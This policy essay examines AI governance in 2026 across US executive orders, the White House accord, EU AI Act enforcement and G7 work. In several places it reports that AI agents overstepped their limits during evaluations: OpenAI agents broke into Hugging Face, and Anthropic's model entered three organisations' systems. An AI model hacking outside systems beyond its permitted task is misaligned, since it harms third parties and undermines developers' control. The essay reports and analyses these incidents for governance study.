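In April Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their own software first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

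Mythos had harmed nobody, so it was not a focusing event in the strict sense. It was closer to the biologists' letter of 1974, which also gave a warning before any accident. This time the warning reached the president within two months. Trump postponed signing an order on the subject in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the order he signed on 2 June, developers are asked for 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Defense One reported the change under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

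The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), combines an opportunity frame with a security frame. In the opening paragraph, Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He uses "innovation" five times in the body of the order and never uses "safety". The word "risk" appears only in "insider-risk", meaning the danger that someone with access to a model will steal or leak it. The fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls Trump the "most forward leaning President on innovation in American history".

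Yet the order set up a review of frontier models, which the administration had lacked since it cancelled Joe Biden's reporting duty. The NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency, would design classified tests of how well models can hack, and its director would set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two would choose together to help protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had released Mythos in a similar way on its own initiative, but under the order the government would get access before other partners.

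All of this was voluntary for developers, and Trump added a clause specifying that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The order's binding duties applied to government departments, which had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of their own computer systems.

The review covered only hacking, whereas Biden's reporting duty had also covered biological weapons and self-copying. Trump's order would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, saw this as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. It also noted that the order left the key term undefined and provided no new money, and that the review would miss models if a big developer declined to take part or if 30 days was too short.

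Loss of control did come up three days later in a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but as something to consider when choosing systems. Trump wanted the agencies to have the most advanced models available, and he asked for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Action Plan of 2025 had given a similar military reason for research on control.

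Developers may also have found the June invitation less voluntary than it looked. By 9 July, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government therefore has more power over releases than its published policy suggests, and companies don't know in advance what will lead to a suspension. The service suggested that Congress look at how the suspension would affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

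### The break-in and the unpublished framework

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

This was a focusing event because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim, and had a cause clear enough for headlines. Unlike most of the threats the June order dealt with, it had no human enemy behind it. The order had directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and it protected American models from foreign theft. Neither measure applied to agents that attacked an outside company during their own developer's test. British ministers had faced the same problem fitting loss of control into a security frame, but for them loss of control was still hypothetical.

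The order required officials to have the voluntary testing framework ready by 1 August, and they finished it that month. As of 10 September the White House had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Anthropic had disclosed what CBS called the fourth AI hacking incident of its kind.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which skills matter. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Without seeing it, nobody outside the government and the companies could tell which developers had joined, which models were covered, or whether a failed test required any action. Secrecy kept out critics of the old nuclear monopoly in much the same way.

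The secrecy also meant that most of what the public learnt about dangerous behaviour by AI agents came from the companies themselves, journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Nuclear regulators learn about accidents because reactor licences require operators to report them. In the summer of 2026 no federal agency had a comparable role in AI, and the first state laws requiring reports filled only part of the gap.

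### A new name and a safety accord

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. By the afternoon of 30 September the standards agency NIST had renamed its introductory page on the subject, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still describes the same work on research, testing and guidelines.

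The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), kept the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*). This definition covers even spam filters, and the new name did not change any company's legal duties.

The change in image could still matter. Most people who write about frontier risks use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, and they usually mention it as a danger. In Washington it became a favorable name for everything from chatbots to weather models. An official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the older sense now has to explain first that she does not mean the software her colleagues already use. The change also makes the number of mentions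 of "AI" in federal documents a poor measure of attention, because the new terminology caused that number to collapse in the autumn of 2026.

The second document of the day was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page signed by Trump and by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

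1. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's control and monitoring systems work as intended.
2. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.
3. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
4. An internal team checks that all these controls are working.

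One purpose of the third item is to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In June the administration had worried about people using models to hack. By September it was also asking companies to keep models from hacking unprompted, and the president had signed a text that used the word "alignment", which the June order had left out. All the frontier risks that ministers had listed at Seoul were back in some form.

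The accord was much weaker than the Seoul commitments because none of its four layers includes a threshold, a deadline or a promise to stop. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It does ask for outside auditors, as the Illinois law will, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said they would report to company boards, so the public and the government would not necessarily see their findings.

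The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The accord's vague mention of future "laws or regulations" gives both readings some support. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke at the White House that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His view of regulation had not changed since his speech in Paris nineteen months earlier.

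Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which Basu also describes, put the danger more strongly and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States face lawsuits if they hide material risks from buyers, but no comparable penalty applied to companies that understated their risks in the accord.

### The Super Intelligence Force

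Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a task force to carry out the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. The director coordinates the spy agencies, while the FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive conduct by companies under long-standing laws. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

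Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write standards for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, and the SEC oversees a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The brokerage industry runs this body, which writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. By law, brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and the SEC must approve its rules. An AI body without a statute could write equally good standards, but it couldn't make companies follow them or stop companies from leaving.

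The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This goes further than the accord, at least in words, but whether it is a rule depends on what happens to a company that does not report.

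### The testing centre moves towards the White House

The obvious body to receive such reports would be the federal testing centre that Biden's officials founded as the AI Safety Institute and Howard Lutnick renamed CAISI. In the autumn of 2026 it got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found the centre in poor condition. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April it hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since run it in addition to NIST. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

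The White House had already given much of CAISI's area of work to other agencies. The 2025 Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack and weapons risks. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough for review and runs the process with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. The order mentions the Commerce Department only as a department to consult, and it does not name CAISI.

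Two former officials told AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect staff still at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said in a statement that Trump had established the Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

The shift could work in either direction, and its defenders have a reasonable case. Specialists in a small unit of NIST can know a great deal about a model without any senior official hearing of it. Someone in the White House who reads their results can call a chief executive, order a delay or find money. Some supporters of the move told AP it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Britain's experience gives some support to this view, since Burnham took up loss of control after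 his own institute wrote to him directly.

The danger is that the White House has a stake in what the centre finds. Trump has made American dominance in AI part of his legacy, and his staff deal with the companies whose models the centre tests. Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Officials could weaken the centre without doing so, because staff who know that the president's advisers will see findings first may word them more cautiously or choose less awkward tests. Opponents of nuclear power had made the same complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission.

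The arrangement would also be hard to challenge because it is informal. A formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could question and a court could review. Some White House offices are outside the freedom of information law, and presidents often resist letting their close advisers testify. The British government published its institute's letter, and MPs could ask about it in public. If CAISI sent a similar warning to the White House, voters and legislators might never find out.

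### What the public wanted

Most Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good even before these incidents. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Over that period, the White House talked almost entirely about opportunity. At the end of September, after the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents, the figure was 53 per cent. This measure of public opinion had barely changed, although official attention had jumped.

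The question is about daily life, and people can be alarmed by rogue agents without expecting one to affect them day to day. The same September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. Even after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the public's worries were closer to the administration's security frame than to the loss of control that had brought frontier risks back to the White House.

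The public and the administration disagreed much more about what to do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The day before the poll came out, Trump had asked the leaders of AI companies to police themselves, but only 24 per cent of respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in those leaders.

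Other surveys had similar results. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred required reviews of models to voluntary ones by 65 per cent to 22. The institute campaigns for regulation and presented each choice as a pair of policies, which tends to produce decisive answers, so the Quinnipiac result is the better evidence. In a Fox News poll published five days before Trump signed the June order, 77 per cent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

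However, most people will call an issue urgent if a pollster asks, and few had AI in mind when they thought about voting. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts in May which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1 per cent chose AI. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution*, a July survey by a centrist think tank, found voters far more concerned about immediate, practical risks than about abstract threats. Politicians have a lot of freedom when an opinion is widely held but seldom acted on, though it can quickly hurt them politically if something makes people care.

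### Weighing the causes

Each possible cause should have left traces in the timing of the government's steps and in what they covered.

New capabilities best explain the June order. Trump signed it about two months after the Mythos announcement and five or six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack can't have caused it. The order also mostly concerns finding and patching software flaws, the problem Mythos had raised, and doesn't mention biological weapons, about which there was no comparable news.

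The September accord came after the incidents and, unlike the June order, covers a model that hacks without instructions. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and Reuters also linked the meeting to reports of rogue agents. The incidents seem to be the likely reason that a White House that had avoided the word "safety" in June held a lunch about it in September.

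Company lobbying probably influenced how the government responded to the risks more than whether it paid attention to them. Developers benefited from the cut from 90 days to 30, the clause ruling out licences and the reliance on self-policing, though the published record does not show who asked for what. Not all companies wanted to keep the subject quiet. Anthropic had publicised the danger of its own model, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. A developer that fears careless rivals or a patchwork of state laws has some interest in a federal tester with a good reputation, but less interest in one that can stop a release.

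The midterm elections of 3 November mainly help explain the accord Trump signed in September. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* appeared a week before the accord. On the day of the signing, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails on AI, and that voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42 per cent to 29. Republicans scored lower on AI than on any of the other six issues in the poll. Sixteen per cent of voters had no opinion, more than on any other issue, so Republicans could still hope to win them over. Reuters also noted that local anger about data centres and their use of electricity threatened Republican candidates, though this has little to do with frontier risks. A one-page accord that cost the industry almost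 nothing would make political sense for a president in that position.

The election can't explain the White House's interest in frontier risks in June, when few voters considered AI their top issue. The White House was still citing the Force and the promised report on risks on 8 November, five days after the vote, but that is too soon to show whether its interest would outlast the election.

Rivalry with China can't by itself explain the change, because it was as strong in 2025, when the administration paid frontier risks little attention. It does explain much of the framing. Officials justified the June measures partly as a way to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries, and opponents of regulation say that strict rules would let China catch up. Rivalry can also lead towards cooperation. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed dialogue with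 China as one of the Force's priorities.

Most likely, Mythos gave officials a security reason to look at frontier models, the incidents added a safety reason, and the election determined when Trump made a public show of it. The industry's influence and the administration's dislike of regulation then kept the remedy voluntary. The incidents don't explain everything, since the agencies that responded to them had begun work on frontier models in June.

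### Was this a punctuation?

What leaders said about AI certainly changed suddenly. The president, the speaker of the House and half a dozen chief executives on the White House driveway were talking about AI safety, a subject Vance had set aside in Paris. Opponents of nuclear power needed a decade or more of protests and lawsuits to get that much attention. AI safety got it in six months, in large part because of the companies' own announcements.

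During 2026, the NSA, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Trade Commission and the intelligence director all gained a formal role in frontier AI, which looks like the start of positive feedback. But the centre with the most experience of testing models had no permanent director, had stopped publishing and had a budget of $10 million.

Rules changed least, and between June and November the administration created no published legal duty for a developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. The accord fits Baumgartner and Jones's thermostat rather well, in that critics complained about danger, the people in charge made a modest concession, and the criticised arrangement went on much as before. But the pressure in 2026 came from events as well as critics, and a concession to critics does not prevent further incidents.

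The suspension the administration imposed on Anthropic does not fit this picture of restraint. It suggests that officials will use coercive power when a model frightens them, and that they prefer to decide case by case. Congress has not defined this power, and officials could use it again at any time or stop using it when advisers change.

By the theory's standard, 2026 brought a burst of attention but not yet a burst of policy. In American crime policy in the late 1960s, the two came within a few years of each other. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The clearest sign of a real change would be a legal duty to report incidents, with a penalty for failing to do so, which three states already have.

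## The European Union: an opportunity agenda laid over a binding law

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. This duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. Both rules come from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, shortly before its leaders began to talk about AI mainly as a source of growth. Over the next two years they promised large investments, withdrew one proposed AI law and postponed much of the Act, but the duties on frontier models started on time.

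### How the Act sorts risks

The Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It classifies other uses as high-risk, including sorting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and running safety systems in critical infrastructure. Companies may sell AI for these purposes only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and almost all other uses are unregulated by the Act.

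General-purpose models don't fit this scheme, because one model can serve as a tutor, a programmer and a recruiter. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers added one. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three are the frontier risks that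 ministers had discussed at Seoul.

### From Draghi's report to the omnibus

The opportunity argument against the frontier duties is older than the Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary self-regulation for general-purpose models, although Kraus points out that France had suggested regulating them only 18 months earlier. In between, the French developer Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. The three governments lost most of that argument in December 2023. Schaefer (2026) recalls in *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised the finished Act as a way of carrying European values into a new era.

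In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States mostly in technology, and that it needed to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year. He complained that many of the EU's roughly 100 technology laws tried to prevent risks in advance. The report is the most influential European statement of the opportunity frame, and its example of such rules was the AI Act's extra duties on frontier models, those above a computing threshold.

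At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it private. About €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes the summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power and get AI into industry. In her speech, von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, then promised to cut red tape.

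That same week the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that week, but he can't have been the main cause, because France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election. A revised EU law on defective products covers software that injures people or damages their property, but not discrimination, so a job applicant whom an AI system rejected unfairly lost more legal protection from the withdrawal than the victim of a faulty medical device.

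In April 2025 the European Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing centres, data, skills, wider use of AI and help complying with the AI Act. The Commission's main web page on the law, *AI Act*, presents the Act and the plan as parts of one package that protects people and strengthens investment. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act, and the Trump administration lobbied against it.

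In September 2025 Draghi shifted his focus to the rules on high-risk uses and asked for a pause in them, saying that the Code of Practice had now clarified what model developers had to do. On 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to simplify the Act and delay the high-risk rules. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others.

### What legislators put off and what they kept

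The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June 2026. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council approved it on 29 June and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
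| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
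| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus delayed the rules that protect job applicants and borrowers by 16 months but kept the original dates for frontier duties and the powers to enforce them. According to the law firm Orrick, it also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

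Some of the changes are permanent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the omnibus is formally known, narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems will count as high-risk. It also softens companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, so that companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, states that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. That is nearly right, but the duty on staff understanding had applied since February 2025.

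An opportunity frame does not always push everyday harms off the agenda while leaving frontier risks on it. The new ban concerns an everyday harm, and a scandal led legislators to tighten the law on it during a campaign for simplification. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission began investigating the social network X under another law in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok chatbot appeared there. Those victims could see what had happened to them and who had supplied the tool. By contrast, people rejected by CV-sorting software rarely learn that software was involved, so newspapers have few cases to report. The delay also affects rules on some physical dangers, not only unfairness, since it covers medical devices and critical infrastructure.

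### The argument over simplification

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies mostly follow these standards to show that they meet the high-risk requirements, so a small manufacturer could reasonably ask how to comply without them. European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would check compliance. Legislators accepted that these problems had made the burden heavier than expected, and wrote that they were easing it "without reducing the level of protection".

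Supporters could also point to Europe's weak position in AI. According to CEPA, 20 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and Europe has under 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The Act can't have caused much of this weakness, since few of its rules applied in 2025, though fear of future rules may have discouraged some firms.

The omnibus disappointed people on both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". Critics whom Schaefer describes object that the EU rewrote a law it had barely applied. Their objection is serious, because nobody could measure what the high-risk rules cost or prevented before they took effect. The assurance about the level of protection also holds only once the delay ends, since the Act's safeguards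 will not cover people who apply for jobs and loans before December 2027. The delay may not be the last, because the standards bodies had published only one of the missing standards by October 2026, and companies could make the same case for postponement again.

Missing standards don't fully explain why legislators treated the two groups of rules differently. No official European standards exist for general-purpose models either, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, relying instead on the Code of Practice. When the standards for high-risk systems came late, the Act would have let the Commission write its own specifications for those systems too. That would have been a much larger job, though, because high-risk systems range from exam software to surgical robots, whereas the Code has to suit a few dozen developers.

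Cost probably mattered as well. The high-risk rules apply to banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, and national governments can speak for them. The duties on the most capable models fall mostly on American companies. In 2023, when a European company expected to bear the cost of those duties, its government used the same talk of opportunity to attack them. The opportunity frame seems to have weakened whichever rules threatened a large European interest at the time, which by 2025 were the high-risk rules on everyday uses.

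### Why the frontier duties held

The Commission could drop the AI Liability Directive by itself because it was only a proposal. The AI Act was already law, and its duties would take effect on schedule unless legislators changed them. Postponing some of them took eight months and the consent of Parliament and the Council, and the change was finished with less than a week to spare. Anyone who also wanted to delay the duties on frontier models would have had to win a second argument before the same deadline, when Anthropic's Mythos had just put AI-assisted hacking in the news.

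The Act had also created officials whose jobs depended on it. The Commission opened the AI Office in 2024. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff by July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team. For a year before the enforcement powers began, these officials held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. When members of the European Parliament asked about Mythos, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, could say how many people were working on advanced models. Agence Europe reports that she also reminded them that answering requests for information would become compulsory in August. British ministers had experts too, but no date when answering such requests would become compulsory.

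Most of the companies had already done the work needed to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, which France had tried to protect in 2023, all signed the Code of Practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. A signatory that has already paid for its evaluations would save little if the duties disappeared, and it might see a rival like Meta gain. New laws in California and New York require similar safety frameworks anyway.

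The high-risk rules also had a deadline, but many countries had no working supervisors and few companies were ready. The approaching deadline strengthened the case for delay, because nobody could properly apply the rules. Deadlines protected the part of the Act for which officials and companies had prepared, much as Europe's directive on genetically modified crops lasted because governments were already making decisions under it.

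### Whether the Commission will use its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model, which no official can do under the three American state laws. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The maximum in California is $1 million for each violation.

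But the Act can't oblige officials to use these powers, and the Commission calls dialogue its "first tool of choice". It also has reason to fear retaliation from Washington. After it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay a very big price. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget, so the opportunity agenda could still weaken enforcement through the budget, without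 anyone amending the Act.

The first test came almost at once, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face days before the powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained at the end of July that Europe had stayed silent. On 16 September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, took this as support for a slowdown. Earlier, in May, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, had presented regulation as a source of European influence, telling a Dublin audience that how the EU governs AI would shape its geopolitical position.

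Virkkunen announced enforcement at a summit framed around opportunity, held in Dublin on the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe’s Competitiveness" (gov.ie, *International AI Summit 2026*). In her speech on 14 October, she said the AI Office had sent developers formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office had found the documents insufficient.

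By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and both break-ins happened during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission's position is that the companies may have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a model that has broken into another company's servers is in the real world, though legislators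 probably had planned trials in mind. Timing is another problem, because the duties applied in July but the power to fine companies for breaching them did not.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the rules are inadequate, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released. Closing the gap would take another amendment, which requires a Commission proposal and votes in the Parliament and the Council. The procedure that protected the frontier duties from the omnibus would also slow any attempt to strengthen them.

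## Frontier risks in other international venues: the G7, the United Nations and US-China talks

The EU is the only international body dealing with AI that can fine a frontier developer. The others depend on governments choosing to raise frontier risks and keeping their commitments. From February 2025, the hosts of the AI summits stopped following up on the Seoul commitments, and a few months later the G7 dropped frontier risks as well. In 2026, the United Nations, the American and Chinese presidents, and a group of governments and companies meeting in Paris took up frontier risks again.

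### The G7 from Hiroshima to Alberta

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no founding treaty. The members take turns chairing it for a year, and the chair largely sets the agenda. Kraus shows that the G7's texts on AI from 2016 to 2018 were mostly about growth, though they mentioned safety, bias and misuse.

Japan took over the G7 presidency for 2023 a month after ChatGPT came out. That year the G7 governments held talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's voluntary measures include testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves, investing in cybersecurity and respecting intellectual property. Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's adviser on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that American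 companies had made to the White House. The G7 published it in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and its definition of severe risks was much the same as the summit's.

The G7's 2024 texts, under Italy's presidency, were more mixed. Pope Francis addressed the leaders and called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. Ministers issued an action plan on AI at work that repeatedly noted risks, and a policy paper on AI and tourism that was mostly about opportunities but had several pages on dangers. Ministers were now considering AI as it affected their own departments, which kept risk in the texts but moved the focus away from the most capable models.

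In June 2025, at a summit in Alberta, the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. They promised to help small businesses adopt AI and to find the energy AI needs. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". They did not mention AI-assisted biological attacks, which the Hiroshima code had covered, or fraud using deepfakes.

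G7 texts need every leader's agreement, so a single member can keep a subject out. The United States had a reason to do so, since its Action Plan, published a month later, criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", and the Hiroshima code refers to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that the Americans objected, and Canada's government, which held the chair, was also keen on growth.

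The G7 never withdrew the code. In early 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme for companies to report how they apply it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that, under France's chairmanship in 2026, G7 governments made commitments on child safety at Evian and discussed sharing information about incidents. The leaders had stopped talking about the code, but officials and companies could still use it, and later negotiators could cite it instead of starting again.

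### The network of institutes

In the autumn of 2024 the Biden administration announced an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the EU. They planned to share methods for testing models so that each country could use the others' results. The network had no power over developers and no common list of risks, since each member tested for the risks its government cared about.

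Britain and the United States then renamed their institutes, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes only a method and no longer mentions safety as the purpose, so members could use it to cover tests of how well a model hacks or how well it translates Swahili.

The members kept working together in 2025. Several jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses, and the British and Canadian institutes signed a cooperation agreement. Howard Lutnick also told the American centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its staff are therefore supposed to help foreign testers find dangers in American models while resisting the rules that foreign governments might write as a result.

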